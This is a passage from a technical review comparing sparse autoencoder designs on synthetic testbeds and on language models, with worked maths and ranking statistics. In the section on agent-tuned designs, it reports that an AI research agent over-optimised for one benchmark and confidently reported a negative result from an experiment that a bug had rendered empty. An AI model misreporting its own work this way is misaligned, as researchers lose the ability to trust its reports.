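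On TPP, the SAEs on the random model scored higher than those on the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against blaming the metric for this, because TPP measures changes in classifiers' accuracy and the classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy. That caution is fair when comparing models, but a good TPP score is still no evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned. The chess testbed's scores separated trained from random networks much more clearly.

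### Probing and steering without an SAE

Some simpler methods beat SAEs at the tasks researchers want to use SAEs for. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and others, tested probing. According to Chanin's summary, classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression on the activations when data were scarce, labels were noisy, or the test data differed from the training data. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and others, tested steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations. Chanin reports that SAEs did worse than prompting the model, and worse than steering with the difference between two average activations.

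SAEBench contains a similar gap. A supervised method reached 0.87 on RAVEL, while the SAE in Chanin's repeated runs scored 0.706. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks, but they keep those tasks to cover different aspects of SAE quality. All their SAEs scored well above a weaker baseline, probing single entries of Gemma's activation vector, which had an accuracy of 0.65.

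The baseline results don't change how the SAEs rank against each other, but they can make that ranking less useful. Someone who wants the best classifier may have no use for the best SAE, even if a testbed identified it correctly. Kantamneni's work also led to sae-probes.

### Giving dominant latents more weight

A newer benchmark questions how SAEBench averages over latents. Its automated interpretability score samples latents at random, so a latent that hardly contributes to the activations counts as much as one that contributes constantly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose to take account of each latent's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input:

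$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

They evaluated hundreds of SAEs, including those from SAEBench. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs over 30%. The most dominant latents were systematically harder to interpret than the rest and were more often near-duplicates of other latents.

Weighting interpretability scores by dominance, meaning each latent's share of the activation, could reorder methods. Suppose one dictionary has 1,000 latents, of which ten supply 30% of the activation and score 0.6 each, while the rest score 0.9. In a second dictionary, every latent scores 0.85. The first dictionary has the higher plain average, at 0.897. Weighted by dominance, its score is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is lower than the second dictionary's 0.85.

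Sparser SAEs tend to rely more on a few dominant latents, a pattern Zhang and Wang found in 17 of 18 combinations of design and width on GPT-2 Small. The weighting could therefore change which L0 looks best, as well as which design does. Even with the weighting, the scores still depend on another language model's judgement. A testbed that scores every latent equally would need the same weighting before anyone compared its ranking with the one from language models.

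## Methods followed from testbed to language model

Researchers have tried only a few methods on both a testbed and a language model. For most of these methods, they used different measures in the two settings, so agreement or disagreement between the results is easy to overinterpret.

### p-annealing and Gated SAEs

SAEBench offers a check on the board-game ranking because its seven designs include standard, Gated and p-annealed SAEs. Only the fourth board-game method, a Gated SAE trained with p-annealing, is missing. The two studies give these orders, best first:

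| Measure | Studied model | Order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | Chess model | Gated, p-annealing, standard |
| Loss recovered | Gemma 2 2B, L0 below 100 | Gated, p-annealing, standard |
| Coverage | Chess model | Gated and p-annealing about equal, then standard |
| Absorption | Gemma 2 2B | p-annealing, Gated, standard |

The whole ranking by loss recovered carried over. The comparison is nearly like-for-like, since both studies used the same measure and the same open-source training library, and several researchers worked on both. The baseline may differ slightly, because SAEBench cites a later Anthropic training recipe for its standard SAE.

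The board-game result also came before the language-model result, so it was a prediction for p-annealing. It was hardly a prediction for Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already shown to beat standard SAEs on language models. A random ranking of the three methods would also match the language-model ranking one time in six.

However, the match is weak evidence for the value of ground truth. Measuring loss recovered doesn't require a list of features, so a researcher could have obtained the same forecast from any small transformer.

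Coverage does need the list, and it has no exact counterpart in SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues found that p-annealing consistently beat Gated SAEs on absorption. So in both settings, p-annealing does better against Gated SAEs on a measure of concepts than on loss recovered. This is encouraging, but absorption and coverage measure different things.

Single-latent sparse probing is more like coverage, because both score the one latent that best detects each labelled property. Wide standard SAEs at high L0 came first on this probing metric in SAEBench, whereas standard SAEs came last on chess coverage. The scores fall within a narrow range, so this reversal may not mean much either. The ranking therefore appears to roughly transfer when coverage is compared with absorption, but not when it is compared with probing.

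### How Matching Pursuit selects latents

A standard SAE scores all its latents against the same input at once. A Matching Pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) chooses one latent, removes what that latent explains, and scores the latents again on the remainder:

1. Set the residual *r* to the activation vector.
2. Take the dot product of *r* with every latent's direction, and pick the latent with the highest value.
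3. Add that value to the latent's activation.
4. Subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, or until the residual is small enough.

If the chosen latent has direction *w*, with length 1, the update is

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - (w^{\top} r)\, w$$

For example, take the input (3, 1) and a dictionary with three directions:

| Direction | Score on the input (3, 1) | Score after the first step |
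| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The two directions that score highest on the input overlap heavily. MP-SAE picks (1, 0) first, which leaves the residual (0, 1). It then picks (0, 1) and reconstructs the input perfectly. An encoder that chose both latents from the first column would pick (0.6, 0.8) second, though a trained SAE can adjust its encoder weights to avoid some of these mistakes.

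Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that the reconstruction error of their MP-SAE cannot grow from one step to the next. MP-SAE has no separate encoder matrix, so it has about half as many parameters as an ordinary SAE of the same width.

### A toy tree and handwritten digits favoured MP-SAE

The MP-SAE's design comes from a hypothesis in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) that features on different levels of a hierarchy have perpendicular directions, while features on the same level may overlap. For example, the directions for "dog" and "cat" might overlap, while both are perpendicular to "animal". After an MP-SAE subtracts the "animal" part, the remainder should indicate the kind of animal.

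The paper tests this on a synthetic tree adapted from the one in the Matryoshka study. The tree has 20 features: 11 parents, three of which have three children each. With little overlap between features, standard and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents into the children. Matryoshka SAEs kept the levels apart but gave siblings directions that pointed slightly away from each other. Only MP-SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the overlap within them. It still recovered both at moderate overlap, but did worse on both at high overlap.

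The other evidence came from images. On four pretrained vision models, MP-SAE explained more variance than other designs at the same sparsity. On CLIP, which represents pictures and captions in one space, most standard SAE latents responded to only one of the two, while many MP-SAE latents responded to both.

Costa and colleagues also trained MP-SAE and four standard designs directly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With 1,000 latents, MP-SAE reconstructed the digits best at every sparsity level they tried. With ten active latents, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the other designs levelled off. Its early steps tended to select latents that looked like whole digits, and later steps added pen strokes.

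The researchers could compare the features MP-SAE learned with the true ones only on the synthetic tree. Nobody has a list of MNIST's true features, so it isn't a testbed in the strict sense. On MNIST, they could measure reconstruction but had to judge the learned concepts by eye.

### MP-SAE on Gemma 2 2B

Chanin later trained three MP-SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 32,000 latents. Two had an L0 of about 85, and the third had an L0 of about 265. He compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs of the same width and L0, trained on the same 300 million tokens.

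MP-SAE again had the best reconstruction, but every MP-SAE did clearly worse than the other designs on sparse probing, with one latent and with 16. Matryoshka SAEs showed the least feature absorption, and the MP-SAEs showed much more than BatchTopK, although the MP-SAE design was meant to handle hierarchies.

A small example suggests why a more flexible encoder could increase absorption. Suppose a parent feature and a child feature are both present at strength 1, with perpendicular directions *p* and *c*. The dictionary has one latent along *p* and an absorbed latent along *p* + *c*, scaled to length 1. Their dot products with the input are 1 and 1.41. MP-SAE picks the absorbed latent because its dot product is larger, and this latent reconstructs the whole input, leaving nothing for the parent latent. An ordinary SAE has to learn encoder weights that keep the parent latent off when the child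 is present, whereas MP-SAE keeps it off without learning anything extra and can use the saved step for another feature.

Saving steps this way helps little when the encoder has enough steps for every active feature, which may be why MP-SAE recovered the small tree. But a language model probably has more active features than any SAE has steps.

Chanin doesn't claim his test is rigorous. He trained one SAE per setting and left out SCR and TPP because they ran too slowly. He also says the absorption metric might not suit this design, though he couldn't think of a reason why it wouldn't. But the results were consistent across probing and absorption, and at both sparsity levels. Training an MP-SAE with a variable number of steps took roughly 24 hours, compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE.

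The reconstruction result therefore transferred from digits and vision models to a language model, but the result on hierarchies didn't. *From Flat to Hierarchical* does not claim that MP-SAE is better in general, and it warns that the method may work poorly on flat or entangled features.

In this case, two testbeds also gave conflicting results for MP-SAE, which ranks first on the 20-feature tree but low on SynthSAEBench by both F1 and MCC. The results on Gemma match those on SynthSAEBench, but Chanin had the Gemma results before the benchmark existed.

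### Snap loss: a remedy that made little difference

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso proposed snap loss to remedy hedging, the mixing of correlated features in an SAE with too few latents. Snap loss switches the reconstruction loss partway through training from the squared error to the length of the error vector.

The earlier hedging example, in which a single latent has to serve a common feature A and a rarer feature B, shows why this might work. The average errors are:

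| Direction of the latent | Squared error | Plain error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Along A | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Tilted 19 degrees towards B | 0.115 | 0.208 |

Squaring gives large errors more weight, so allowing a small error on the many inputs with A alone lowers the total squared error by reducing the larger errors on the rarer inputs with B. Without squaring, this tradeoff no longer lowers the total error, and the correct direction is best.

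Chanin and his collaborators then trained Matryoshka SAEs with and without snap loss on the residual-stream layers of Gemma 2 2B, using about 32,000 latents and 750 million tokens. They saw little practical difference between the two versions, whose explained variance differed by less than one percentage point on most layers. Explained variance doesn't measure hedging directly. The researchers released both versions and asked others to report any meaningful difference.

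One possible explanation is that a language-model SAE always leaves a large error from features it has missed. Suppose that error has length 10. Adding a perpendicular error of length 1 raises the total to √101, or about 10.05, while adding one of length 2 raises it to √104, or about 10.20. Doubling the small error therefore adds about four times as much to the total, just as it would if the error were squared. The remedy works in the earlier example because there is no other error, which isn't true in a language model.

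### Designs tuned by an AI agent

MP-SAE and snap loss came from researchers' theories about what SAEs get wrong. In 2026, Chanin used the SynthSAEBench testbed more directly, telling an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to raise scores on it. The agent worked in a loop, each time choosing an idea, writing the code, training an SAE and reporting the result.

The starting point was the Matryoshka SAE, with an F1 score of 0.88. The agent reached 0.95 overnight. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, it reached 0.97, level with supervised probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The final design combined five changes:

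| Change | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Falling *k* | Training starts with more active latents and lowers the number to the target |
| Detached prefixes | The inner prefixes no longer receive training signals from one another, only from the full reconstruction |
| LISTA encoder | The encoder corrects its first answer once |
| TERM loss | Training gives more weight to inputs with large errors |
| Sorting by frequency | The latents that fire most often go into the inner prefixes |

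Some of these were options in Chanin's code or ideas he suggested. The agent found the LISTA encoder and the TERM loss in the literature by itself.

LISTA comes from a 2010 paper on fast sparse coding. In outline, the encoder computes a first code *f*, checks what the reconstruction missed, and adjusts:

$$f_{\text{new}} = \sigma\big(f + \eta\, W_{\text{enc}}(x - \hat{x})\big)$$

The agent got the best results with a single correction and η = 0.3. With more than three corrections, or a learned η, the SAE explained more variance but its latents followed the known features less well. MP-SAE, whose encoder also works from the residual, similarly improves reconstruction while its latents follow the features less well.

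The TERM loss replaces the average loss over a batch of *N* inputs with

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} e^{\,t L_i}\Big)$$

where *Lᵢ* is the loss on one input. The agent used a *t* of about 0.002. An input with a loss of 300 then has about 1.5 times as much influence on training as one with a loss of 100. Chanin describes the improvement from this change as minor.

On language models, the results so far are poor or unclear. The LISTA encoder seems to break with η = 0.3. With a smaller η, Chanin couldn't separate the encoder's effect from noise, and SAEBench metrics often moved in opposite directions. He estimates that a proper test of one change can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. He thinks sorting by frequency is almost certainly an improvement, but hasn't shown it. Llama Scope, a public collection of language-model SAEs, had already used a falling *k*, but that doesn't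 show that it helped. Nobody appears to have published a decisive test of the five changes since.

Another researcher had set agents to work on the same benchmark and got a different solution, with an F1 score of 0.989. Their method, leave-one-out refinement, works on an SAE that someone has already trained. For each active latent it computes

$$s_i = w_i^{\top}(x - \hat{x}) + f_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2$$

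The method scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with the error that would remain if that latent were removed, and sets the latent to zero if the score is below a threshold. Suppose a latent with a direction of length 1 has an activation of 0.5, and the current error has a dot product of −0.4 with that direction. The score is only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, because other latents already cover most of what this one adds.

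Part of the gain from leave-one-out refinement may come from the benchmark's threshold of zero, which counts weak false firings against a latent. The supervised probes had tuned thresholds, and refinement has a similar effect for the SAE. Sparse probing on a language model trains a classifier on the activations, and that classifier can already learn to ignore weak firings, so refinement might help less there. The researcher hadn't tried it on SAEBench, although the test would take fairly little compute because the SAE needs no retraining.

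### Selection

Anyone who tries many variants and keeps the best will overestimate it. If 100 variants are equally good and their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. With ten variants the figure is about 1.5, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2.

This would be a serious problem on language-model benchmarks. Single-latent probing scores have a standard deviation of 0.026 across seeds, as noted earlier, so the best of 100 identical designs would appear to lead by about 0.065. That is more than most published differences between designs on that metric.

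Random noise is less of a problem on SynthSAEBench. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's plots, the spread between seeds is too small to see for most designs, so it can't explain a rise in F1 from 0.88 to 0.97.

But an agent can also select variants that fit this particular set of synthetic data, and such an advantage survives any number of repeated runs. A variant's score has roughly three parts:

$$\text{score} = g + q + e$$

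Here *g* is how good the variant is in general, *q* is how well it happens to suit the testbed, and *e* is noise. Suppose *g* and *q* are independent and vary equally between variants, and noise is negligible. The best of 100 variants then leads the average by about 3.5 standard deviations of *g*, and on average half of that lead comes from *q*. Only the other half would carry over to a language model. If the variants don't differ in *g* at all, none of the lead would carry over.

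Chanin suspects that the agent over-optimised for the one synthetic model, and he planned to build a set of synthetic models with different properties. An agent could tune on some of them, and the researcher could hold out the rest for the final score. This would remove much of the bias from *q*, but not the part due to properties that all the synthetic models share and language models lack.

Selection can also discard good ideas. In one round, the agent's experiment tested nothing because of a bug, but the agent confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It corrected this only after Chanin told it to check the code.

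Human researchers also choose among variants, but they usually try fewer and keep less of a record. A paper that introduces a new SAE design seldom reports how many other designs were tried on the same toy data.

### Findings that came before the testbed

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso claim more for SynthSAEBench than these cases would suggest. They write that performance on it "transfers to results on real LLM SAEs", and support this with five findings that researchers had already made on language models:

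| Finding | Known on language models since | Does it compare designs? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matryoshka does well on concepts despite weak reconstruction | 2025 | Yes |
| MP-SAE does badly on concepts despite strong reconstruction | 2025 | Yes |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU are nearly equal | 2024 | Yes |
| SAE latents detect concepts less well than supervised probes | 2025 | No |
| A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision | 2024 | No |

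All five matches are retrospective, because the benchmark's designers already knew what a realistic testbed should show when they chose its hierarchy, correlations and firing rates. Nothing suggests that they adjusted the data until the results agreed, but a simulation with many free settings can reproduce known results without predicting new ones well.

The adjustments to JumpReLU's settings and to Matryoshka's dead latents are reasonable steps towards a fair comparison, but they could also let the researchers' expectations influence the result.

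The language-model evidence for MP-SAE is also limited. It consists of Chanin's own test on Gemma, which measured concepts only by probing and absorption. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally in some comparisons, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0 in one of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's earlier studies.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also have a good case. Their benchmark's agreement with language-model results wasn't guaranteed, since another team's run on the same data put Matryoshka last. Matryoshka also kept its lead on concept quality in nearly all of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's ablations, whereas settings chosen to force a match would probably have given a more fragile order. They present the benchmark as a complement to language-model tests. If a failure known from language models appears in data with known features, researchers can look for its cause, which is useful even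 if rankings don't transfer.

A stronger test would start with a result found first on the testbed. One candidate is the paper's finding that MP-SAE uses overlap between directions to improve its reconstruction. If the same is true in language models, MP-SAE's reconstruction advantage should shrink in models with more dimensions, where directions overlap less, but nobody seems to have checked this.

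The agent-tuned designs are another forward test, because they were recommended from testbed results before anyone had tried them on a language model. The LISTA encoder failed there at its recommended setting, and whether the other changes work is still unknown. This is only one attempt, and it followed heavy selection, but it is the most direct evidence so far on whether improvements found on SynthSAEBench carry over to language models.

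### Supervised probes above SAEs

Supervised probes detected known concepts better than ordinary SAEs did, both on testbeds (SynthSAEBench and the game models that Karvonen and colleagues studied) and on language models. This consistent result doesn't rank SAE designs against each other.

The agreement is unsurprising, since probes, unlike SAEs, are trained on the labels used in the test. There are now exceptions on synthetic data, where the agent-tuned SAE matched the probes and leave-one-out refinement scored higher than they did. If probes still beat these two methods on language models, then even this comparison will not have transferred for the designs most heavily tuned on a testbed.

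### The cases together, and how much they can prove

| Method and question | Testbed result | Language-model result | Like for like? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gated against p-annealing, loss recovered | Gated ahead | Gated ahead at low L0 | Nearly |
| Gated against p-annealing, concepts | About equal on coverage | p-annealing ahead on absorption | No, different measures |
| Matryoshka, absorption | Parent latents keep firing | Much less absorption | Same failure, different measures |
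| MP-SAE, reconstruction | Best on SynthSAEBench | Best on Gemma | Yes, though the Gemma result came first |
| MP-SAE, hierarchy | Best on a 20-feature tree | More absorption than BatchTopK | Same failure, different measures |
| Snap loss, hedging | Favours the correct direction in a small example | Little practical difference | No, hedging not compared directly |
| LISTA encoder, η = 0.3 | Part of a design that raised F1 to 0.97 | Seems to break | No, different measures |
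| Leave-one-out refinement | F1 of 0.989 | Untested | – |

These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, because researchers chose which methods to follow up, several rows concern the same method, and most rows have no repeated runs on language models.

A direct test would compare the complete rankings on the testbed and the language model, but with few methods only an extreme result would be convincing. With five, only a perfect match or an exact reversal would meet the usual two-sided 5% standard. Five methods have 120 possible orders, so if the order on the language model were random, one of those two results would occur in 2 of 120 cases, or 1.7%. If two neighbours swap places, Spearman's correlation is 0.9, and a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would occur in 10 of 120 cases, or 8.3%.

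With seven methods, the rankings can differ somewhat, because a correlation of about 0.79 is enough. One method could move three places, shifting the three it passes by one place each. A move of four places would lower the correlation to 0.64, which is too low.

The published studies fall short of even these numbers. SynthSAEBench's original comparison and SAEBench share only four designs, which are standard, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Four designs can be ranked in 24 orders, so even the most extreme results, a perfect match or an exact reversal, have a 2 in 24 probability of occurring by chance, and no result could pass.

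Random order is also an easy baseline to beat. Newer designs usually outperform the standard L1 SAE on both testbeds and language models, so a ranking by publication year might also correlate with language-model results. To justify its use, a testbed would have to predict the order of recent designs better than publication year does.
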